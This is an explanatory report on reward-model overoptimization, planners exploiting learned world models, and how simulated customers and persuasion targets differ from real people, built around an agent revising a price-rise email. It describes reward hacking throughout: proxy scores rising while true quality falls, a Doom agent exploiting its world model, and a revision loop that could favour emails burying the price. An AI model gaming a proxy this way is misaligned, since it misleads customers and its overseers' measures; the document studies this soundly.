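With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the real result of best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 147 drafts. A company that wrote ten times that many would lose only about 6% of the gain, and it would have to write about 24 million to lose all of it. In the blind-spot example, the gain peaked at 70 drafts and was gone by about 750, whereas a parabola with the same peak would not reach zero until about 1.3 million. The measured curves are smoother, perhaps because they average over many questions. A company usually has one email to send, so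 its case is more like a single question, where the gold score can jump about, as it did for the riddle.

The normal model, with its independent errors, predicts that the real result will fall short of its estimate but not that it will decline, so the decline must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection favors answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Consistent with this, β fell smoothly and the best attainable gold score rose as they made the proxy larger.

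More training data also helped, but only past about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

The real result peaked at almost the same KL divergence whether the model writing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Only two sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

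The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose developers split a search of length *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new proxy on new labels before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is *k* times the gain of one stage of length *d*/*k*, or *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*). That is β*d* log *k* more than the gain with a single proxy. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation from the fitted curve, and it can't hold for very short stages.

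KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a much larger KL divergence. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. Their general explanation is that a model can change a great deal without affecting either score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A limit on KL divergence is therefore of little use until someone has measured how gold score changes with KL divergence for the method in question.

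### What later measurements confirmed and revised

The real result can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell with all three methods. With loose limits on KL divergence, models were often at their best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

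The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, but a parabola in *d* fitted about equally well, so the logarithm in that formula may have no special significance. The real result began to decline almost at once for models with 1 billion parameters, but showed little or no decline for models with 6.9 billion trained by the most cautious of the three methods. Correcting for answer length, a well-known weakness of such training, shifted the curve, but the result still rose and then fell.

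How much search a given amount of data can support was less clear from the original measurements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for it. They assume that true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that the proxy learned from *M* comparisons, and that a fraction *p* of all possible responses is relevant to a given request. If the search may move the output by at most *K* nats, the gain in true value cannot exceed

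σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The first part comes from a standard inequality that limits the gain to at most *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for every positive *t*. Minimizing this over *t* gives σ√(2*K*). For best-of-16 the limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect proxy would achieve 1.77σ, so the limit is fairly tight. The second part holds because the comparisons contain information about at most 2*M* responses, and the gain can't exceed the expected value of the best relevant one among them.

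Once *K* passes log(1 + 2*pM*), further search cannot raise the limit. In best-of-n, KL divergence is roughly log *n* − 1, so the useful number of drafts grows at most in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The limit doesn't fall with further search because it describes the best possible use of the data, but a real proxy can do worse.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 requests. Aouad and colleagues varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. This peak rose in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, log *M* for 99.0%, and *M* itself for only 57.1%. If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), the 500-fold increase from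 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

The real result can also start to fall much earlier than the best-of-n figures suggest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions.

| Training step (of 476) | KL divergence | Proxy score | True accuracy on 84 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
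| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The model had lost a third of its accuracy while its KL divergence was still under 0.01 nats, less than a twenty-fifth of the divergence produced by choosing between two drafts. By the end of training, its answers had become wordier, with more citations and legal phrasing. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Training software often records KL divergence per token rather than per answer, which might explain part of the contrast. If so, that is another reason not to apply one system's limit in nats to another system.

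There is also a theoretical argument for expecting the real result to rise and then fall when the stakes are much higher. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed, wrongly specified objective tends to cause a catastrophe because of its competence. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with the right intermediate capability produces valuable results. The result depends on those conditions, and a price-rise email doesn't offer the range of outcomes the paper considers.

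### Four shapes and a theorem

The true value does not rise and then fall in every search, and Khalaf and colleagues define when it does. They consider a search with an adjustable strength, such as the number of drafts, where more strength raises both the average proxy score and the KL divergence. They say *reward hacking* occurs if there is a strength beyond which the average true value is always lower than it was at that strength. They call the largest such strength the hacking threshold, which corresponds to the turning point.

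In their account, a search takes one of four shapes, depending on how true value varies with proxy score at the two ends of the range.

| As the search gets stronger, true value | Among the lowest-scoring drafts, a higher score goes with | Among the highest-scoring drafts, a higher score goes with |
|---|---|---|
| rises throughout | higher true value | higher true value |
| rises, then falls | higher true value | lower true value |
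| falls, then rises | lower true value | higher true value |
| falls throughout | lower true value | lower true value |

One of their examples can be worked out by hand. Let the true value of a draft at position *u* be proportional to *u*¹²(1 − *u*), scaled to have a maximum of 1. It rises with the proxy score until about the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the top. If the search picks the draft with the highest proxy score out of *n*, the expected true value is proportional to *n*/((*n* + 12)(*n* + 13)). The expected value is 0.19 for one draft, peaks at 0.68 for 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. The peak comes this early even though the proxy is a good guide to more than nine-tenths of possible drafts.

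The name Khalaf and colleagues give their main theorem, the inevitability of reward hacking, is misleading because the theorem also allows the real result to rise steadily.

Even the limit of one turn, given earlier as proved for best-of-n, doesn't hold in general. The appendix requires only that the true value is bounded, never negative and not zero everywhere. That isn't enough. Suppose customers are content with a draft (true value 1) if its proxy score is in the bottom half, or between the 95th percentile and the 99.995th, and discontented (true value 0) otherwise. The bottom half might be plain emails, the next group gushing ones, the group above that warm but clear, and the top 0.005% emails that bury the price. The chance that customers are content with the best of *n* drafts is

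0.5ⁿ + 0.99995ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ.

| Drafts | Chance that customers are content |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 |

The curve falls, rises and falls again. A company that tried four drafts would conclude that search does harm, and one that tried 100 would conclude that it works almost perfectly. Neither company could tell from its results what happens at a million drafts.

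The proof makes a technical error in applying a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Under that theorem, if a function changes sign once, its average changes sign at most once as the distribution shifts. The function must stay fixed, but the one in the proof contains a term that depends on *n*, so it changes with the amount of search. The theorem does give a sound result for best-of-n under the stronger condition that true value, plotted against proxy score, turns at most once. The curve of average true value against the amount of search then also turns at most once.

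That condition may often be roughly true, and it holds in the worked example above. In experiments with trained proxies, Khalaf and colleagues found cases where the gold model's score rose and then fell, and others where the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start. HedgeTune, their method for locating the turning point, relies on there being only one and needs a sample of true scores.

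### A planner searching against its own model

Unlike a reward model, which scores finished text, a *world model* learns to predict how an environment responds to actions. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions is doing something closer to planning with a world model. Developers have known for years that agents can exploit such models. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent learned to put out the fireballs as they formed, which the real game doesn't allow. In one version of the imitation, the monsters hardly ever fired. Agents trained in that version usually got a perfect score of 2,100 there, but did worse in the real game than an agent acting at random.

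That failure occurred after training. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens in each round of a single search for a plan. This is the closest measured case to a revision loop. They used world models that other researchers had released, along with the planners supplied for them. In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door to reach another room. The model receives pictures of the start and the goal, and predicts a compressed description of what the agent would see after each block of five actions.

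The standard planner, called the cross-entropy method (CEM), works in rounds:

1. It draws 300 possible action sequences.
2. The world model predicts where each one ends. The predicted cost is the distance between that end and the goal.
3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to them.
4. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the final distribution as its plan.

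Normally only the final plan is carried out, but Tian and colleagues carried out the plan from every round in a simulator, starting afresh each time. On 148 Wall problems with a world model called DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the plans appeared to be improving when judged only by the model's predictions.

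An *adversarial* plan is one that the model predicts will reach the goal but that doesn't. Of the problems a planner solves in at least one round, its *adversarial rate* is the share that its final plan fails to solve. On Wall, the planner had a working plan at some point for 122 of the 148 problems but lost 64 of them by the end, a rate of 52%. Stopping the search at the same round on every problem would recover only some of these plans. No single round solved more than 56% of the problems, although 82% were solved in some round, because the search found and lost working plans at different times on different problems.

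The rate varied widely across the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner tested. The second planner, MPPI, gives more weight to sequences with a lower predicted cost but doesn't discard the rest.

| Task | World model | Adversarial rate with CEM (problems lost, of those solved in some round) | Adversarial rate with MPPI (same) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
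| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

In six of the thirteen combinations, the planner lost at most 8% of what it had solved, and in two it lost nothing. Some loss is expected even without exploitation, because a plan that barely succeeds in one round may barely fail in the next. A long search against an imperfect model is therefore often harmless, but a developer could not have predicted from the list of models and tasks which combinations were safe. For the same task and planner, the loss was 52% with one world model and 14% with another.

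Tian and colleagues could not reliably identify failed plans from the world model's predictions. They took problems that the planner had already solved and tested whether various scores separated later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad plan as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a block. The distance between the predicted end and the nearest training example did no better than guessing. The best of several other tests for unusual predictions reached 0.63. The predicted futures looked normal because the planner had selected them for resembling the goal.

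On Wall, they traced the problem to a mistake in the training data. The pictures show the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. The world model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After retraining on corrected labels, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The labeling mistake had caused nearly all the damage, but the model's ordinary test error had not revealed it.

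A lower test error isn't a sign of lower risk. On the TwoRoom task, a technical correction cut the model's test error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

The researchers also measured how the predictions became less reliable during the search. After 10 rounds on Wall, on average 85% of the predicted difference in cost between two candidate plans was real. After 20 rounds, only 44% was. In the normal model, this fraction stays the same however long the search goes on. Here it fell because each round drew its candidates from around the previous winners, and more and more of those winners were plans with inaccurate predictions.

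Widening the search and lengthening it had different effects, and neither was safer on both tasks. On Wall, tripling the number of candidates per round raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.45, while doubling the number of rounds lowered it to 0.28. On Cube, the extra candidates lowered the success rate from 0.64 to 0.59, and the extra rounds made no difference.

Keeping each action within the range of the training data helped on Wall but did not help on Cube, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. A check that compares the planned actions with the model's predictions worked better, raising success on Wall to 0.76.

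Most published tests of such planners would not have shown this, because they let the agent see the real result and plan again. When allowed a second plan, the standard planner solved 88% of the Wall problems, partly because a default setting stops each search after 10 rounds. An agent that has already emailed every customer can't use a second plan in the same way.

### From independent drafts to revision

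The measurements give good reason to expect that a revision loop will often improve a message at first and may later make it worse, while the predicted approval keeps rising. They can't be used to predict when the decline would start, because the reward-model curves describe independent drafts or a long course of training, not an agent rewriting a draft in response to criticism.

The best-of-n formula for KL divergence holds only when the drafts are independent, so it doesn't apply to *n* rounds of revision. Ten independent drafts can move the output by at most 1.4 nats, but ten rounds of revision have no such limit, because the planner starts each draft from the last and has read the simulator's comments. Suppose the planner would write an email that buries the price only once in a million attempts without prompting, and the comments reliably lead it to write one by the tenth round. The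 loop has then moved the output by at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2.7 million drafts to move it that far.

A hundred rounds of revision may also leave the email almost unchanged if the comments concern only spelling. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of the amount of search, since it can overstate or understate it.

The agent also can't easily work out the true figure. It would need to know how likely the whole loop was to end on this particular email, which means adding up the probabilities of every series of comments and rewrites that could have led there. Many commercial models don't provide even the simpler half of the calculation, the probability of writing the email unprompted. A figure in nats would also describe the wording, but customers care about where the price is.

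Experiments on revision with a reliable measure of the true result are still rare. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes one in which a model converted images of tables into text, then revised its output for eight rounds in response to a judge model's criticism. The researchers had the correct table in every case. Revision produced better versions, but the judge mostly failed to identify them. Almost no combination of judge, scoring format and tie-breaking rule reliably beat choosing a round at random on both sets of tables tested. The scores were close to noise, so selecting on them wasted the improvements from revision, which is a different failure from exploitation.

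The simulator also differs from a reward model, which developers train on a known number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues use that number to derive a limit on how much search the data can support. A language model instructed to play a customer has no equivalent number for price-rise emails. A company might tune those instructions on the few past emails whose reception it knows, but that is another search against a proxy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers who tuned a judge of code quality on ten cases got one that fitted those cases but not human judgement in general.

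The method Tian and colleagues used applies to other settings better than any of the numbers do. They found the turning point by trying out the plan from every round, so they didn't need a theory of the model's errors. A company that sends many similar messages could do something similar by sending the drafts from rounds 1, 3, 10 and 30 to small random groups of customers and comparing the actual complaints with the predictions. The result would apply only to that simulator, planner and kind of message, so the company would have to repeat the test after changing any of them.

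## Where simulated people differ from real people

Simulator errors that favour one kind of plan over another mislead a search, so their direction matters as well as their size. Comparisons of simulated and real people give some idea of both.

### Simulated customers cooperate too much

The largest direct comparison comes from customer service. τ-bench tests AI agents on requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, with a language model playing the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

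The likeness index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare how simulated and real customers behave: their style, how they give out information, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds, and the sixth compares customers' ratings of the agent. For each kind of behaviour, if simulated customers show it at rate *M* and people at rate *H*, the score is 200 · min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*). For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase such as "please" or "thanks", against 15.3% of people's, for a score of 48.

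The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

| | Real people | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, numbers and other identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
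| Tasks in which the agent succeeded | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

In one task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person playing the customer pointed out the mistake twice. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it apologised for the confusion and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. A simulated customer who adapts to an agent's mistakes makes the agent look more competent than it is.

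Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, or about 0.7 points out of five. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale, but its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. These are averages over conversations with a single agent, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.1 would rank several agents wrongly.

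Using a more capable model doesn't reliably make simulated customers more realistic. Likeness to real customers rose with general capability among OpenAI's GPT models but not dependably in other families. Even among the GPT models, GPT-4o scored slightly below the smaller GPT-4o-mini (71.2 against 72.1). The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than those tested, but these results give little reason to assume that they are more lifelike.

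Prompting the simulator to act like a more realistic customer didn't help much either. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional messages became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

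The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were paid to play a role, and customers with their own money at stake may well object more than they did, which would make the real gap wider. Most participants were English-speaking Americans. The researchers counted behaviours by matching words and phrases, so they couldn't always tell whether an angry phrase was a reaction to an error.

### Simulated people change their minds more easily

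An agent usually writes to customers to change what they think or do. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested messages encouraging people to use less plastic and support action on climate change. The participants were about 1,200 real Americans, the same number of simulated people built from those Americans' profiles, and the same number of simulated people who were wholly invented. Some participants read a fixed text and others talked to a chatbot. All answered the same questions before and after.

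The table gives some of the average changes, as a fraction of each scale.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated from real profiles | Invented people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +0.014 | +0.050 | +0.101 |
| Intention to act sustainably | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.187 |
| Sustainable consumption | +0.017 | +0.139 | +0.246 |
| Self-reported use of single-use plastic | +0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

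The last row is the oddest. A short conversation can't change how much plastic someone has already used, yet the simulated participants' answers dropped by about a fifth of the scale, while real people's answers hardly moved. Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the models were giving socially desirable answers.

Before the main experiment, they had also used simulated people to choose which persuasion strategies to test. They compared seven strategies on 15,000 simulated participants and kept the four that worked best, including one that asked people to imagine their future selves. With real people, most of the four had no significant effect. The simulation had badly overestimated their strength. They may still have been the best of the seven, but the experiment can't show whether they were, because the other three were not tested on real people.

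Across the four remaining strategies, those that moved simulated people more tended to move real people less. The correlation was about −0.9 for both climate beliefs and policy support. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since each is based on only four points. One other measure did reach significance, at −0.97, but the researchers tested several measures.

A common response to such results is to use simulations only to rank options and to ignore the predicted size of each effect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines simulated participants as scientific evidence, warns that the ranking will be coarser than it looks, and that only comparison with human data can show how much coarser.

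Simulated people may still rank options much as real people do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with "digital twins", models given data about a particular person and asked to answer as that person would. In one test, both rated how much privacy was violated in six scenarios, which differed in whether a company tracked people or targeted them using their past behaviour. The twins' ratings were much lower than those of their human counterparts, and a twin's answers were almost uncorrelated with its own person's. Yet the average ratings put the scenarios in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is encouraging for a company sending one email to everyone, which needs only the average. But the twins' ratings were also coarse, with every twin giving a 1 to all three scenarios without tracking or targeting.

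Ranking fails when simulated and real people respond to different features of a message. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. In each pair, only one reply had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the original poster and judged each reply separately. Their error rates ranged from 41% for GPT-5.5, the best model, to 46%, compared with 50% for guessing.

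The strongest signs of a persuasive reply, such as length and links to evidence, were the same for models and people. But replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely to persuade people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no association) and less likely to persuade the models (0.91). The models also underweighted emotional appeals and overweighted the writer's credentials. An agent that revised a message to persuade these models would tend to repeat the reader's own terms and mention its qualifications. These are correlations in existing posts, so deliberately changing a message might not have the same effect.

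Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted far too many arguments, while GLM-4.7 rejected too many, so simulated people are not always easier to persuade than real people. All eight models still agreed with one another considerably more than with the people.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models persuade people with particular personalities, offers evidence that simulated people can react similarly to real ones. Five people described themselves and then debated various topics with a model that tried to change their minds. Simulated people built from those descriptions had the same debates with the same model. A judge model scored the persuasive effect at 4.94 out of 9 for the real participants and 4.77 for the simulated ones, so the simulated people were slightly harder to persuade. Scores for conversation quality were also similar.

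This is a useful but small counterexample to the large gaps in the environmental study. It covers 50 conversations, and the scores came from a model rather than from people reporting whether they had changed their minds. The correlation between matched conversations was only about 0.45. More importantly for a revision loop, the persuader stayed the same throughout, so the comparison tests whether simulated people are about as persuadable as real ones on average, but not whether both would prefer the same message out of several.

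### Choosing a message by its simulated reception

The early study of simulated audiences by Liu and colleagues did test that. Their method, Explore-Generate-Simulate, has three steps, all carried out by GPT-4.

1. *Explore.* The model writes three ordinary pieces of advice for a situation and one deliberately unorthodox one.
2. *Generate.* It writes three messages for each single piece of advice and each pair. With four singles and six pairs, that makes 30 candidates.
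3. *Simulate.* It invents the relevant audiences, gives each a weight, and plays each audience comparing every pair of messages. The message that wins the most comparisons is the chosen one.

The researchers applied this to eight situations, from an airline's statement after a fatal crash to a barista hoping for a tip. Then 652 people in the UK rated the messages from 0 to 10, with about 20 ratings per message.

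The chosen messages averaged 6.44, compared with 5.89 for messages that GPT-4 wrote after reasoning step by step (*chain-of-thought*) and 5.50 for messages it wrote directly. These published averages count the bargaining situation twice, because the researchers also ran it without the unorthodox advice. Over the eight original situations, the chosen messages averaged 6.42 and the chain-of-thought messages 5.88. The average candidate scored 5.72, lower than the chain-of-thought average, so the advantage over chain-of-thought came entirely from selection.

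| Situation | Average candidate (standard deviation) | Chosen candidate | Highest-rated candidate | Pairs on which simulator and people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement after a plane crash | 6.03 (0.66) | 7.95 | 7.95 | 63% |
| Argument in a marriage | 6.18 (0.79) | 7.80 | 7.80 | 65% |
| Barista and customer | 4.08 (1.84) | 5.40 | 6.25 | 64% |
| Product launch | 6.03 (0.57) | 7.05 | 7.05 | 67% |
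| Sharing a secret | 5.36 (0.84) | 5.55 | 7.30 | 78% |
| White lie on a date | 6.75 (0.61) | 6.70 | 8.00 | 43% |
| Bargaining for a vase | 5.95 (0.54) | 5.85 | 7.20 | 53% |
| Dating profile | 5.41 (0.68) | 5.05 | 6.50 | 41% |

In three situations, the simulator chose a message that people rated as highly as any of the 30. Overall, it achieved about 45% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have. The true share is probably a little higher, since the highest of 30 average ratings is partly due to luck.

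In three other situations, the chosen message scored below the average candidate. The largest loss, for the dating profile, was only about half a standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and a random choice would do at least that badly about three times in ten.

The pairwise comparisons are better evidence of a real fault in the simulator. For the dating profile, the simulator agreed with people on 41% of all pairs, but on only 31% of the pairs whose human ratings differed by at least one point. Random mistakes should become less common when one message is clearly better, so the lower agreement on these pairs suggests that GPT-4 predicted the reverse of some of people's preferences.

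#### The vase and the social-media offer

The bargaining case is an example of one such preference. Jill wants a discount on a $30 vase at a craft market, though she would pay the full price. The unorthodox advice was to offer to promote the artisan's work on her social media in return.

Twelve of the 30 candidate messages used this advice. People asked to imagine being the seller gave those messages an average rating of 5.56, compared with 6.20 for the other 18. The simulator tended to favor the messages that used the advice, and the one it chose included the offer. Across all pairs of messages, the simulator agreed with people 53% of the time. For the 24 pairs where human ratings differed most, by at least 1.5 points, agreement fell to 33%.

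When Liu and colleagues removed the 12 messages and reran the selection, agreement rose to 69%, and the new choice scored 6.60 instead of 5.85. The simulator was therefore reasonably accurate on ordinary bargaining but inaccurate on one tactic. The researchers could identify this weakness because they had human ratings for every candidate. An agent using the method on its own would have seen only that the social-media offer scored well in simulation.

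Banning unorthodox ideas would have a drawback, because messages with unorthodox advice did better than the others in four of the eight situations. People also agreed less with one another about these messages, so even a human panel would judge them less reliably.

This experiment involved one round of selection and no revision. Choosing the best of 30 moves the output by at most 2.4 nats, and the planner never saw the simulator's comments. If it had read that the simulated artisan liked the offer, it could have put a more elaborate version into every later draft. The raters also judged how they would react in an imagined situation, which is closer to an actual reaction than a simulated score is, but still isn't an actual reaction.

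GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may well have learned more about bargaining. But a simulator's instructions can matter as much as what it has learned. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 predict which of two Reddit comments had received more votes. Telling it to play a reader who likes funny comments raised its accuracy from 60% to 70.5% on a cooking forum, but lowered it from 79.4% to 61.9% on a strict social-science forum.

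### Simulators that train better assistants

Researchers can also judge a simulator by how an assistant trained on it performs. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, each with a different simulated user. Judge models scored the resulting conversations.

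The two main kinds of simulator were a language model told to play a user, which is the usual method, and the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people worked with pairs of assistants on writing tasks, such as a blog post or personal statement, and chose the better response at each turn.

| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
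|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained original | 50.6% |
| Trained with simulator that learned from real users, against untrained original | 58.1% |
| Trained with simulator that learned from real users, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people had no overall preference for the trained assistant. The optimization brought no measurable benefit, though it didn't reach the point of making the assistant worse.

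Suh and colleagues think the role-playing simulator was too predictable. Its messages were clear and cooperative, so the assistant practised on a narrow range of conversations. Giving the simulator varied personalities helped somewhat on a benchmark built from real users' requests, but neither that nor using a larger role-playing model closed the gap. But when the simulator that had learned from real users was enlarged from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate over the original on that benchmark rose from 67.9% to 75.0%.

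This seems to conflict with the customer-service comparison, where simulators specially trained to imitate users scored lower on likeness than many general models. UserLM-8B, for example, scored 62.0. Zhou and colleagues attribute agents' low success rates with these small models to the models' difficulty following the detailed role instructions that τ-bench requires. Open-ended writing depends less on such instructions and is closer to the conversations the simulators learned from. If that explanation is right, a company choosing a simulator for its emails needs a comparison on similar emails rather than a general ranking.

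### Accuracy on the plans a search reaches

Suppose an agent writes 30 drafts of the price-rise email. Its simulator ranks 29 of them in the same order customers would, but the draft that buries the price comes first instead of last. The simulator's ranking is wrong only for the 29 pairs that include this draft, out of 435, so it matches customers' preferences on 93% of pairs. Yet an agent that relies on it will always choose the worst email. The same would happen with 1,000 drafts and one such error, even though the ranking would match on 99.8% of pairs.

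The eight communication situations contain a milder version of this. Agreement was highest for sharing a secret, at 78%, but selection gained only 0.19 points there. Agreement was 63% for the plane crash, yet the simulator picked the top-rated message. This can happen because average agreement counts every pair equally, while the result of a search depends on the few candidates at the top.

A simulator can also accurately predict reactions to behaviour it has seen but fail when the agent does something else. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) studied this using recordings of developers working with coding agents. The developer's messages in a recording respond to what the old agent did, so they can't be replayed to a new agent that acts differently. A simulator has to predict what the developer would have said instead.

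One comparison of several simulators included SWE-Together, an earlier one that follows a script of the developer's real messages and decides when to send each. On the original recordings, a judge model rated SWE-Together's replies almost as close to the developers' own as those of the new simulator, SWE-WhatIf (51.3 against 53.2 out of 100).

The researchers then replayed each session with two new agents. One was told to repeat the actions that the developer had objected to, and the other was told to avoid them. If the simulated developer is faithful, the second agent should do better. With SWE-WhatIf, it did better in 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With SWE-Together, the figure was 55.6%, not significantly better than chance.

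An error analysis, in which a model labelled 178 replays for each simulator, suggests why. In 96.1% of its replays, SWE-Together at least once let the agent carry on where the real developer had stepped in. Its script had no message for the new situation, so the simulated developer mostly accepted the agent's work or told it to continue. SWE-WhatIf, which represents what the developer wanted and why, let the agent carry on in this way in only 5.6% of replays. It had other faults, such as asking for work the developer never requested, which happened in about half of its replays.

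Even in SWE-WhatIf, the simulated developer doesn't react to anything the recording gives no evidence about. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the real developer never expressed a view on comments, the simulated one won't object. This rule makes sense for a faithful replay, but a planner searching against the simulator would find that faults nobody has complained about before carry no penalty. The simulated developer also reads every action the agent takes, while a real one may skim, just as the simulated customers read all four paragraphs of the price-rise email.

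A company that tests its simulator on past emails may still not know how well it predicts reactions to new ones. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how well digital twins predict reactions to new material such as adverts.

### The experiment that is missing

In a direct test, an agent would revise a message over several rounds using simulated people's reactions, and real people would react to the version from each round. No published study seems to have run this full test, but several have run parts of it.

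*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a loop that revises replies to harmful narratives using scores from a judge model. In an early check, human preferences matched the scores only for large differences in persuasiveness, with weak or no agreement on emotional engagement and shareability. After the developers revised their instructions to the models, two people compared 480 pairs of replies. They reliably preferred the refined version when the scores were far apart, but had no consistent preference when the scores were close. This is evidence that a loop can produce real improvement, but it comes from only two raters and includes no round-by-round results.

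Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, measured repeated rounds with real people. A system summarised articles for a given audience, a participant edited each summary, and the system was meant to learn from the edits. With simulated participants, both learning methods beat the baseline after one round and then stopped improving. Among 30 real participants, only one method improved over ten rounds, and those using it showed signs of fatigue and mostly deleted sentences. The two groups also wanted noticeably different texts: for summaries aimed at children, people's edited versions averaged 88 tokens and the simulated participants' averaged 157. But the summaries shown to real participants weren't chosen using a simulator, so the experiment can't show whether optimising for the simulated group would have made them worse for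 the real one.

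## What happens when one model both plans and predicts the reaction

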